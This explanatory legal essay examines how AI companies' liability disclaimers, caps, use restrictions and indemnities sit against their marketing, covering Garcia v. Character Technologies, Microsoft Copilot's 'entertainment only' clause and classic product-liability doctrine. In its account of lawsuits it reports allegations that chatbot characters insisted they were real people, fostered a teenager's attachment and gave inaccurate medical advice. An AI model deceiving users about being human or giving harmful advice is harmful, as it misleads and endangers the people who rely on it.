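# Liability disclaimers that contradict a product's intended use

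## How product liability works and what a disclaimer is

Product liability is the law that determines who pays when a product injures someone. A disclaimer is a statement a seller makes to try to reduce its legal responsibility. Some companies advertise a product for a particular use but, in the contract, warn against that use, forbid it or refuse to accept responsibility for it. Microsoft, for example, has promoted its AI assistant Copilot for work but described the service as entertainment in its terms for individual users. The effect of such a clause depends on the kind of clause and the kind of claim the injured person brings.

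### The clauses people call disclaimers

A single page of terms often contains five different things that go by this name.

A warranty is an enforceable promise about a product. In the most familiar kind of disclaimer, the warranty disclaimer, the seller refuses to promise that the product works or suits any purpose. The usual wording is "as is" or "with all faults". *Products Liability*, a textbook chapter hosted by the University of Iowa, reproduces a longer version from a Dow Chemical agreement. Dow promises that the goods match their description and that it has good title to them, but refuses, in capitals, any warranty of merchantability or of fitness for a particular use.

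A liability cap limits how much the seller will pay if a court finds it responsible. Software companies often set the limit at the fees the customer paid over some recent period, so the limit for a free service is zero or a token sum.

In a use restriction, the seller forbids certain uses or states that the product is not meant for them. A chatbot's terms might rule out use by children or for medical decisions. If someone is harmed by a forbidden use, the seller can argue that the user, not the product, was at fault.

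A warning tells the user about a danger so that they can avoid it. It can prevent injuries, while a liability cap or an "as is" clause cannot. Warnings and use restrictions are easy to confuse because one sentence can serve as both. For example, "Do not rely on this service for medical advice" restricts a use and implies a danger without stating what it is. A seller facing a lawsuit will call that sentence a warning or a use restriction, depending on which helps its case more.

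Finally, in an indemnity, the user agrees to cover the seller's losses, often including its legal costs when somebody else sues. Indemnities matter most between businesses. Suppose a clinic's website has a chatbot that runs on a model from an AI developer (the company that builds an AI model or service and writes its terms). The clinic is the deployer, the business that uses a developer's AI in its own work or product. A patient who has never seen the developer's terms follows the chatbot's bad advice and sues the developer. Under an indemnity, the developer can make the clinic cover those losses.

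### The routes to a claim

For most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, buyers had to look after themselves under the rule of *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware". The textbook chapter uses the horse-drawn buggy to show why this was tolerable. An ordinary buyer could judge the wood and workmanship, and could usually confront the maker, who lived nearby. Buyers of industrial products could do neither, and during the twentieth century US courts and legislatures developed new grounds for suing.

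Breach of warranty, a claim in contract, is the oldest of the modern routes to product liability. Its rules come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial sales that the states have enacted with variations. A seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, describing them or showing a sample, if this forms part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or know it is making a promise.

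Other warranties arise without any statement. A merchant's goods carry an implied warranty of merchantability, which means, among other things, that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. There is also an implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, which arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer wants the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. The textbook's example is a customer who asks a hardware store for paint that will dry overnight because rain is coming, and is sold paint that takes two days to dry. The store has breached this warranty even though nothing was wrong with the paint itself.

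Warranty claims often fail for reasons that have little to do with the product. The claimant must prove that there was a sale, and that it was of goods rather than services. The claimant must also notify the seller within a reasonable time and sue within four years of delivery, even if the defect is discovered later. Someone who used a free chatbot could fail to prove that there was a sale.

The other kinds of claim do not depend on a promise from the seller. Negligence is a claim in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract). The injured person argues that the company owed a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to meet it. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, however careful the company was. Consumer-protection statutes prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, so disputes under them are mostly about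 what the company told the public and whether anyone was harmed by believing it.

Claimants usually plead several of these theories together. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), drafted by Lines's lawyers for the state court in San Francisco, alleges seven counts: strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, two further negligence counts, and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The National Law Review describes a similar mix of theories in the ChatGPT lawsuits coordinated before one California judge. Lines does not plead breach of warranty, so his case has no warranty count that an "as is" clause could apply to.

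### Restatements and the three kinds of defect

Strict liability depends on whether a product is "defective", and US courts take much of their vocabulary for this from the Restatements. These are summaries of US common law, the law that judges make by deciding cases, written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers founded in 1923. Gonzaga University School of Law's *Restatements* explains that a Restatement is a secondary source, not law, but that courts usually give it more weight than other secondary sources. A court may adopt a whole section, borrow part of it or decline to follow it. Some sections do more than summarise. The American Law Institute (2025) describes its Restatements as reflecting the law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court", which leaves the drafters some room to recommend what the law should be.

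Strict product liability spread to most states through section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1964. The Institute's later *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* devotes a whole volume to product liability and, according to the Institute, supersedes section 402A, but state courts can keep applying the older section. Florida's Supreme Court adopted section 402A in 1976. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to apply Florida law to a chatbot. She still started from section 402A and put the newer definition of "product" in a footnote.

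The newer Restatement's lasting contribution is its division of defects into three kinds, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free casebook for law students, sets out. Ladders make the division easy to see:

- A **manufacturing defect** exists when a unit departs from its intended design, whatever care the maker took. One ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rung.
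- A **design defect** is a danger built into every unit that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. The whole model has too narrow a base.
- A **failure to warn** consists of missing or inadequate instructions or warnings. The ladder is sound, but nobody told the buyer its weight limit.

The design category has caused the most argument. According to the casebook, critics object that the newer text appears to make the injured person prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, rather than treating such a design as one possible piece of evidence. That burden could be heavy in an AI case, because the claimant would have to show how the developer might have built a safer model. Manufacturing defects are a poor fit for most software complaints, since users of the same version generally receive the same code. Lines therefore pleads only design and warning defects.

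### Why it matters whether software is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and the Uniform Commercial Code's warranties apply to goods. If a court decides that an AI system is a service, the injured person may be unable to use either and have to rely on negligence and consumer-protection law. The classification also changes the evidence. According to *Built to Blame*, an analysis by the US law firm Epstein Becker Green, a product case examines the engineering, including what the developer trained the system to optimise and which safeguards it built or left out. In a service case, the judge or jury considers whether the people and organisations behind the system met the standard of care.

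Software doesn't fit the older definitions of a product well. Section 402A never defines "product" and only gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The newer Restatement covers tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property. Courts have also refused for decades to treat ideas as products. In 2002, a federal appeals court rejected a product claim over video games, films and internet material that had allegedly led a young man to kill. Judges in such cases distinguish a physical object from the ideas it contains, so a book can be a defective product if its binding cuts the reader's hand, but generally not because it gives the reader a terrible idea.

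An app is harder to divide in this way, and the Garcia order cites decisions that reach different results. In 2023, a California state judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not consider its recommendation algorithms. The same year, a federal judge in California hearing the mass litigation over social media addiction considered the platforms' functions separately and allowed product claims over some of them. In 2022, a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver, because the alleged defect was that the app distracted the driver and the harm did not come from any idea or message in it. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) observed in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that courts hearing AI lawsuits are working through the same terms, "product", "defect" and "design choices", that they had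 previously applied to social media.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also alleged that the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, and that it offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed nearly all of the claims to proceed.

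The judge decided whether Character.AI was a product or a service by applying the old distinction between a container and its contents. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the chatbots wrote. Others concerned how the company had built the app: it did not confirm users' ages, it gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the design defects, if real, made the harmful conversations possible. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

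That line is less firm than it looks, because a chatbot's sentences also result from the developer's design choices about training data and objectives. A later court could place much of what a chatbot says on either side of it. Even so, the ruling gave claimants a way to plead around the objection that words are not products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, interprets the ruling as extending the social media courts' focus on function and design to standalone AI systems.

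The judge also let the other claims proceed. She found a duty of care in negligence because the defendants, by releasing the app, had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. The claim under Florida's consumer-protection statute requires a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. For that claim, the judge relied on characters that insisted they were real people, but noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters held licences. Google remained a defendant partly because it allegedly made a component, a theory that could matter to any company whose model runs inside someone else's app.

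Garcia disaffirmed, or treated as cancelled, any agreement her son had entered into as a minor, and the judge discussed the user agreement only in connection with a claim for unjust enrichment. The judge therefore did not decide how a warranty disclaimer or a use restriction would have affected the company's liability.

The ruling is also preliminary, and it comes from a single trial judge, so other courts need not follow it. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, stresses that such a decision does not settle whether the facts are true or whether the claims would win. The judge also left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, saying only that she was not yet prepared to hold that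 it does. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis of that issue cursory. In July 2025 she denied the defendants' request for permission to appeal early.

No higher court reviewed the ruling, because the parties settled. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the court had dismissed the case and given the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Legal Newsline reported a statement from the families' lawyers that they had settled all their claims against the company, its founders and Google. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*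 records that the settlement was still pending in late February, while an Orlando law firm sought a share of the fees.

Developers still dispute that a chatbot can be a product, the point on which Garcia won. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues partly that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept that, strict liability would not apply, and the developer would need its terms to protect it against fewer kinds of claim.

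The table below pairs each clause with the claims against which a seller would use it.

| Clause | Typical content | Claim it is aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty disclaimer | The product comes "as is" | Breach of warranty, above all implied warranty |
| Liability cap | Damages stop at the fees paid | The sum payable on any successful claim |
| Use restriction | Not for medical, legal or other named uses | Design defect, negligence and fitness for a particular purpose |
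| Warning | The system makes mistakes, so check its answers | Failure to warn, in strict liability or negligence |
| Indemnity | The user covers the seller's losses | Claims that third parties bring against the seller |

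## What AI companies' terms say and what their marketing says

Anyone who uses the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot accepts all five kinds of clause. Four are in the Copilot Terms of Use, which took effect on 24 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft makes no warranty of any kind about Copilot, warns that it can make mistakes, and tells users not to rely on it for important advice. Users also agree to cover Microsoft's losses, including legal fees, from claims connected with their use of Copilot. The fifth clause, a liability cap, is in the Microsoft Services Agreement, the general contract for the company's consumer products, which Copilot users accept at the same time. Under the version in force since 30 September 2026, which the automated terms tracker ConductAtlas captured, a user can recover at most one month's fees, or $10 if the service is free.

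Most of this is ordinary for consumer software. One sentence in the Copilot terms is not: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only."

### The Copilot episode

Reddit users noticed the sentence, and by early April 2026 technology news sites were comparing it with Microsoft's marketing. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot 'entertainment only' while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) cites product pages that promised to "transform the way you work" and chief executive Satya Nadella's remark that Copilot was "becoming a true daily habit". It also repeats a joke from another outlet, Android Authority, that psychics use the same disclaimer to avoid lawsuits.

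Microsoft told Windows Latest that "for entertainment purposes only" was "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing, and that it would change the phrase in its next update. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* partly supports this explanation, tracing similar wording to 2023, when Microsoft's terms described the online services as "for entertainment purposes". But Microsoft presented the October 2025 version as a rewrite that made its terms clearer and simpler. It had therefore reviewed the document, kept a description it now calls outdated, and made it stricter by adding "only".

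It is unclear whether Microsoft has since changed the sentence, which was still online when Windows Latest reported the company's reply. Microsoft's summary of the September changes to its Services Agreement (Microsoft, 2026) includes a renamed Copilot section and a clarification of which versions of Copilot the agreement covers, but nothing about entertainment. This is weak evidence either way, because the sentence is in the separate Copilot terms.

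The sentence also covers fewer people than the headlines suggested. The same document's terms do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version Microsoft sells for office work, unless a particular app or service says they do. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that business customers come under Microsoft's Product Terms and a data protection addendum instead. The $30 a month in The Next Web's headline is the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot for large organisations. The article later acknowledges that the entertainment clause does not cover that product.

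Individuals are in a weaker position. Microsoft says that it may build Copilot into products with their own licences, such as the household subscriptions Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, and that the Copilot terms prevail if the two conflict. A freelance bookkeeper who uses Copilot in Excel through a Personal subscription may therefore be using what the terms treat as an entertainment product. The terms also limit Copilot to the user's "own personal use". Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* had a similar limit, allowing people to use their creations elsewhere for personal, non-commercial purposes.

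For these users, the disclaimer does contradict the product's intended use. In November 2026, Microsoft described Copilot on its website as "AI built to help you get things done" and listed solving problems among its uses.

The consumer and business products have become harder to tell apart. Bishop's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was gradually combining the two apps. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) warns that the single app holds both work and personal accounts, so a user can easily paste company material into a personal chat. If Microsoft still assigns the terms by account, that user has also moved from the business contract to the consumer one, probably without noticing.

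### The other companies' terms

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI mostly ask users to check their assistants' answers, and they restrict a few sensitive uses. They do not call the assistants entertainment. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of these four companies and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as of November 2025. It is mainly for researchers who need to know what they may do with the models, but it also covers professional advice and high-stakes decisions. The table below combines its findings with clauses that ITPro and The Next Web reported in April 2026 and with Microsoft's consumer terms.

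| Company | Relying on answers | Professional advice | High-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | Users should not rely on Copilot for important advice | Nothing in the Copilot terms beyond that warning | Users need appropriate human oversight for decisions that could affect, for example, someone's finances, job or legal position |
| OpenAI | Users must not treat output as the sole source of truth | No tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional takes part | A human must review automated decisions in fields such as housing, credit and medicine |
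| Anthropic | Answers may not always be accurate, and users bear the risk | A suitable professional must take part | A human must be involved, and users must inform the people affected |
| Google | Answers may be inaccurate, and users must verify them | A restriction in the wider API terms, but not in the policy on prohibited AI uses | Requirements for high-risk uses |
| xAI | Users must not treat output as the sole source of truth | Users must not rely on output as professional advice | One clause on important decisions about people, such as those on credit, education or medical care |

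Anthropic's consumer terms also cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater (quoted in Treude, 2026, *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*). Microsoft's cap for users of its free services is $10.

The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compares the October 2023 terms that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI offered to businesses building on their models. All five companies offered their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy, and refused liability for most types of damages. The comparison table marks four of the five as limiting liability to the price paid or to $200 or less, although the accompanying text attributes such a limit to all five. Anthropic's indemnity was the broadest, requiring businesses to cover it against practically any claim related to their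 access to its models, even if they had followed the terms. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, argued that small companies lacked the bargaining power to change such terms and were probably unaware of how much risk they were accepting.

### Which pairs contradict each other

A company contradicts its marketing when it forbids or disowns in its terms a use it advertises. If it only asks users to check the results, the clause is a caution, because the advertised use remains available. Some apparent conflicts are not contradictions because the advertisement and the clause concern different customers, as with the $30 Copilot subscription.

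OpenAI's rule on professional advice is harder to classify. The usage policies that took effect on 29 October 2025 prohibit using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that OpenAI had mainly changed the wording and that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, although some lawyers had celebrated the rule as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that it had not changed how the model behaves. Karan Singhal, the head of its health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would remain "a great resource" for understanding legal and health information.

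Read strictly, Singhal's statement and the policy are compatible, since Singhal was promoting general information and the policy restricts tailored advice. But the two are hard to separate in practice. A tenant who pastes in a lease and asks how to end it early wants tailored advice. If ChatGPT answers, OpenAI has supplied advice that its policy bars the tenant from seeking without a lawyer. The policy therefore conflicts more with what the product does than with how it is marketed.

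OpenAI's terms and marketing come closer to directly contradicting each other on health. In its Service Terms, the company describes its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". On 7 January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and announced that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT questions about health and wellness. Davidson and colleagues call the clause and the launch "somewhat at odds". OpenAI could reply that a question about sleep or diet is not a request for a diagnosis, though how strong that reply is depends partly on ChatGPT Health's own terms. But many health questions are about symptoms, and people who describe symptoms usually want to know the cause.

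Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in the same month. It promoted the product for coordinating patient care, running clinical trials and reviewing prior authorisations (insurers' advance approvals of treatment). Its terms class healthcare as a high-risk use, and Davidson and colleagues see a strategic shift towards selling in that field. But Anthropic permits the use under conditions, including human review, and hospitals and insurers employ people who can meet them. The terms are therefore a caution about the advertised use, provided that the human review is more than a formality.

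Anthropic's European consumer terms may contain a clearer contradiction. In a forum thread that lpcvoid started about the Copilot clause, another user quoted a sentence shown to European visitors reading the terms for the Pro and Max plans: "You agree not to use our Services for any commercial or business purposes". A forum comment is weak evidence, but if the quotation is accurate, Anthropic sells Europeans a plan called Pro that they are not allowed to use for work. In the rest of the quoted sentence, Anthropic disclaims liability for lost profits and lost business, so it may have written the restriction to keep business losses out of a consumer contract and may care little whether subscribers use Claude for work.

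Google's and xAI's clauses about relying on answers are cautions. They would contradict an advertisement only if the company invited people to act on answers without checking them, or offered its assistant as a replacement for a lawyer or doctor.

### Terms that name no suitable use

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined what a consumer in the European Union can learn from the terms of six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. They archived the terms on 6 November 2025 and analysed 21 documents. To compare the services, they wrote 59 questions, in five sections, about matters such as what the company promises about quality, which outputs it prohibits and who is responsible for outputs.

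Four people answered the questions, with a different pair reading the terms of each of the six services. The two readers' answers differed in 86 cases, mostly because only one of them had reported a relevant clause. A member of the team with experience of legal terms then went through the differences with each pair until they agreed. Copilot (24) and DeepSeek (23) account for more than half of the disagreements. Le Chat, the only service whose terms fitted in a single document, accounts for two. Ordinary customers, who don't have a checklist, will probably miss more clauses than the researchers did.

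The researchers found that none of the six companies described the specific features a customer would get or gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy. All six disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice, even for paying customers. They also made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs comply with the rules, although users have no access to the underlying model and get no guidance on how to control it.

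The most important result on intended use is that no company stated what its service was suitable or designed for, although every company listed prohibited inputs and outputs. A customer who wants to know what the product is for must therefore look outside the contract, most visibly to the marketing. Pandit and colleagues note that companies market these services as general-purpose tools while also advertising them for particular tasks. The researchers expect consumers to conclude that the company designed the service for those tasks.

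Copilot fits this result awkwardly because Microsoft's terms did name a purpose, "entertainment", even if the company later disowned it. But the researchers were looking for a specific set of inputs, outputs or scenarios, and "entertainment" is too vague to count. The link to Copilot's terms also took them to a generic marketing page instead of the terms, on several devices, browsers and operating systems.

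Their explanation of the disclaimers is less convincing than their findings. They argue that either the services cannot achieve good quality or the companies are avoiding responsibilities that EU consumer law would impose. But a company could be confident that its model is usually right and still be unable to guarantee any particular answer. The researchers examined the contracts but not the advertisements or the notices that users see inside the services, and they recommended that others study the marketing. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI changed some of their terms or policies after the analysis ended in November 2025. After a preliminary look, the researchers concluded that several of the important problems remained.

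### When the AI acts on the user's behalf

Users can follow a clause that tells them to check the answer only if they have time to check it before anything happens. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, may not leave them that time. It can delete a file or send an order before its user has seen its decision.

Treude compared 14 legal documents for nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini Code Assist, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently, sorted the clauses by subject and discussed the ambiguous ones. They found that the companies treat an agent's behaviour as the user's own use of the service, however much the agent did by itself. Anthropic, for instance, includes manipulating software among the "Actions" that its services may perform, and makes users bear the risk of those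 Actions. GitHub requires users to ensure that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Replit and Cursor also require users to indemnify them.

OpenAI offers enterprise customers an indemnity for some claims about its models' output, but withdraws it if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. Unlike a bare disclaimer, that condition gives the customer a reason to keep the safeguards on.

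Microsoft's consumer terms follow the general pattern, making a user who asks Copilot to take Actions "solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences". Microsoft allows users to delegate these tasks, so the terms do not contradict its promise to help people "get things done". But having the software do the work, which is the advertised benefit, makes it harder for users to supervise the results they have accepted responsibility for. Treude considers the arrangement coherent for tools that assist a person under close supervision, but less clearly adequate as agents become more autonomous. The findings are preliminary, and the study did not include marketing claims in its comparison.

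### The companies' case

AI companies have good reasons for some of these clauses. A ladder maker knows what its customers will do with a ladder, but people may use the same chatbot to write a wedding speech, correct a spreadsheet and explain a blood test within an hour. Its developer cannot test every request. If the developer listed suitable uses, it would either leave out most of what people do with the product or promise too much about the uses it included.

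Errors are also unavoidable, and users benefit from knowing that. Microsoft warns in its Copilot terms that a response can seem convincing and still be incomplete or wrong, which an inexperienced user might not expect. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". She also said that OpenAI intended to shift as much responsibility to the user as it could.

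Companies have a further reason for caution in law and medicine. US states define the practice of law differently and restrict it to licensed people, so a developer that promised legal advice could face claims of unauthorised practice. LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents online, has fought such claims for more than a decade and begins its terms by stating that it is not a law firm. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court accepted that the company was not practising law, because it helped customers fill in forms with their own information. A chatbot that interprets a customer's contract does more than help fill in forms. According to Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer at FisherBroyles, OpenAI's wording also makes malpractice claims harder to bring, because the claimant needs some kind of agreement to provide legal advice.

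These arguments justify warnings better than they justify disclaiming a use. A developer that cannot foresee every use can still describe the uses it advertises and say how well the product performs in them. Pandit and colleagues ask for something similar, namely clear information about features, quality and stability. Developers already publish technical documentation about their models, but the researchers think it is unreasonable to expect ordinary consumers to work through it. The argument from generality is also weaker when a company launches a product for one field, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with health. It does not support Copilot's entertainment clause, because that clause names a single use for a general-purpose tool.

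Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, doubted that anyone could yet say whether OpenAI's revised policy would be a sufficient defence in court. He thought that if a user sued for malpractice, OpenAI might even be able to countersue the user for breaking its terms. He also thought the policy would mostly hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep asking ChatGPT for legal advice.

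## When a contract can exclude liability for harm

An exclusion clause, such as a liability cap or a warranty disclaimer, protects a company only if the user agreed to it, it covers the claim, a court finds it fair enough to enforce, and it binds the person suing, who may never have used the product. In the United States, these conditions tend to favour the injured person when a product causes bodily harm, and the company when the only loss is money.

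### Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors

The leading American case on these clauses arose from a car crash. In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth from Bloomfield Motors, a New Jersey dealer, as a Mother's Day present for his wife, Helen. He alone signed the order form. Ten days after delivery, Helen was driving at just over 20 miles an hour on a smooth road when she heard a loud noise from the front of the car. The steering wheel spun in her hands and the car veered into a brick wall. The car had travelled 468 miles. The crash wrecked the front so badly that nobody could tell which part had failed.

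The trial judge dismissed the couple's negligence claims for lack of proof, but a jury found that the dealer and the manufacturer, Chrysler, had breached the implied warranty of merchantability. Both companies relied on a clause on the back of the order form, which Justice Francis (1960) described in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc*. The print on the front shrank towards the signature line, and the two paragraphs containing the reference to the back were in the smallest type on the page. The back held 65 lines of conditions without headings. About two-thirds of the way down, Chrysler promised to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles if the buyer paid to send them to the factory and Chrysler agreed that they were defective. Under the clause, this promise replaced all other warranties and "all other obligations or liabilities".

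The Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously refused to enforce the clause. Henningsen had not read it and nobody had pointed it out to him. People who sign contracts without reading them normally still have to keep them, but Francis thought reasonable people could disagree about whether this form gave buyers adequate notice. He also doubted that a careful reader would have understood the clause. It never mentioned injuries, so an ordinary buyer would have taken it for a promise about repairs.

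The court also held that the clause was void because it was contrary to public policy, so Chrysler could not have solved the problem with larger type and plainer wording. The wording came from the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose three largest members made 93.5% of American passenger cars in 1958. The dealer had no authority to change it, and a buyer could not get better terms from a competitor. New Jersey's sales statute did allow the parties to vary warranties by agreement, but Francis took this to mean agreements made freely between parties of roughly equal bargaining strength. He also suspected that the uniform terms made manufacturers less careful, since none of them competed on the protection they offered.

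The companies also argued that Helen Henningsen had no contract with them, but the court extended the warranty to the buyer's family and to anyone else who used the car with his consent.

Contracts for AI services, like Chrysler's, are uniform. Pandit and colleagues found that all six of the services they examined disclaimed warranties, so a customer could not avoid such a clause by switching among them. But the court also relied on the fact that many people need a car and that a defective one is dangerous, and a developer would dispute both points for a chatbot.

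### Agreement and coverage

US courts generally ask whether a website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user showed agreement, such as by clicking a button. Users who click can be bound by terms they have never opened. *The Ten Myths of Product Liability* (Reynolds and Kirschman, 2000), written by two lawyers who defend manufacturers, similarly cites decisions enforcing printed disclaimers that the buyer did not know about. Most adults will therefore struggle to escape a clause by saying that they never read it. Children, however, can usually cancel their contracts, as Megan Garcia did with her son's agreement with Character Technologies.

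Even if the user agreed to the clause, it may not cover the claim, because courts interpret exclusions strictly against the seller. Francis recounts a New York case about a machine at Newark Airport that sold flight insurance under an illuminated sign reading "Airline Trip Insurance". A woman bought a policy and died when her plane crashed. The insurer refused to pay because the policy covered only scheduled airlines and, it argued, hers was not one. In 1954 New York's highest court let her beneficiary's claim proceed. It reasoned that a jury could find she had bought cover for that flight, and it required the insurer to show that its interpretation was the only fair one. Microsoft would have the same difficulty if it relied on "for entertainment purposes only" to exclude liability, since the phrase does not mention injury, negligence or damages.

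Careful drafters list every type of claim they want the exclusion to cover. Justice Liu (2025), in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, quotes a manufacturing contract that excluded several types of damages whether the claim was for "breach of warranty, breach of contract, negligence, tort, strict liability, statute, regulation" or anything else. A claimant facing such a clause usually has to argue that it is unfair or that the law forbids it.

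### The rule for personal injury

Henningsen was a warranty case, so Helen could recover only because the court struck down that particular clause. Strict liability in tort made it unnecessary to strike down the clause. *Products Liability* reproduces comment m, an explanatory note to section 402A of the Restatement (Second). Under comment m, the consumer's claim "is not affected by any disclaimer or other agreement", whether the clause is in the contract with the seller or is attached to the product. Because the liability comes from tort law and not from the seller's promise, a seller cannot remove it by refusing to promise anything.

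Section 18 of the Restatement (Third) keeps the rule. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, quotes the section's final draft, under which disclaimers, limits on remedies, waivers and similar clauses "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products liability claims" against sellers of new products for harm to people. Because of the word "reduce", the rule applies to liability caps as well as complete exclusions. The drafters' reason was close to Francis's. They presumed that most users lack the information and bargaining power to protect themselves.

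The rule has several limits:

- **It protects only valid claims.** The injured person must still prove that a defective product caused the harm. The seller can also argue that a warning or use restriction in the same document shows that the product was not defective.
- **It does not cover services.** Section 19 excludes them from the definition of a product.
- **It leaves room for a fair exchange.** The drafters did not decide whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could give up their right to sue in return for an adequate alternative, such as compensation without proof of fault. Microsoft's $10 cap for users of its free services is nothing like that.

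When Steenson wrote, the Minnesota Supreme Court had never specifically held that disclaimers were invalid in product liability cases, but he was certain it would do so in cases involving personal injury.

The rule in section 18 could matter in cases like a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If a court treated ChatGPT as a defective product that caused his injury, section 18 would prevent a liability cap from reducing his damages.

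Warranty claims have less protection. Reynolds and Kirschman call it a myth that warranty disclaimers are void in injury cases. A conspicuous disclaimer can defeat an implied-warranty claim even when someone is hurt, and the injured person then has to rely on strict liability or negligence.

### The Uniform Commercial Code and online services

Some sellers give a warranty but limit what they will pay for breaking it. Consequential damages are losses that follow from the defect, such as medical bills or lost profits. Under section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, found in the Arizona Legislature's *47-2719. Contractual modification or limitation of remedy*, a seller may limit or exclude these damages unless doing so is unconscionable, which roughly means too unfair to enforce. For personal injury from consumer goods, a limit is "prima facie unconscionable", which means the seller has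 to prove that it is not unconscionable, as the *Sales and Leases Outline* explains. The Code makes no such presumption when the loss is commercial. The Vermont Legislature's version extends the presumption to "dangerous instrumentalities".

The section also lets the buyer use the Code's ordinary remedies if a limited remedy turns out to be useless, or fails "of its essential purpose". Chrysler's promise to replace any defective part sent to its factory would probably fail this test, because nobody could identify the part that had failed in the Henningsens' car.

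The presumption about injuries has a gap because a seller who disclaims every implied warranty, as section 2-316 permits, may have no warranty left to breach, and so no damages to limit. Vermont has closed this gap for consumers with a provision, quoted in *Disclaimer of Warranties; Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act; Third Party Beneficiaries under § 2-318*, that makes disclaimers of implied warranties unenforceable in sales of consumer goods or services.

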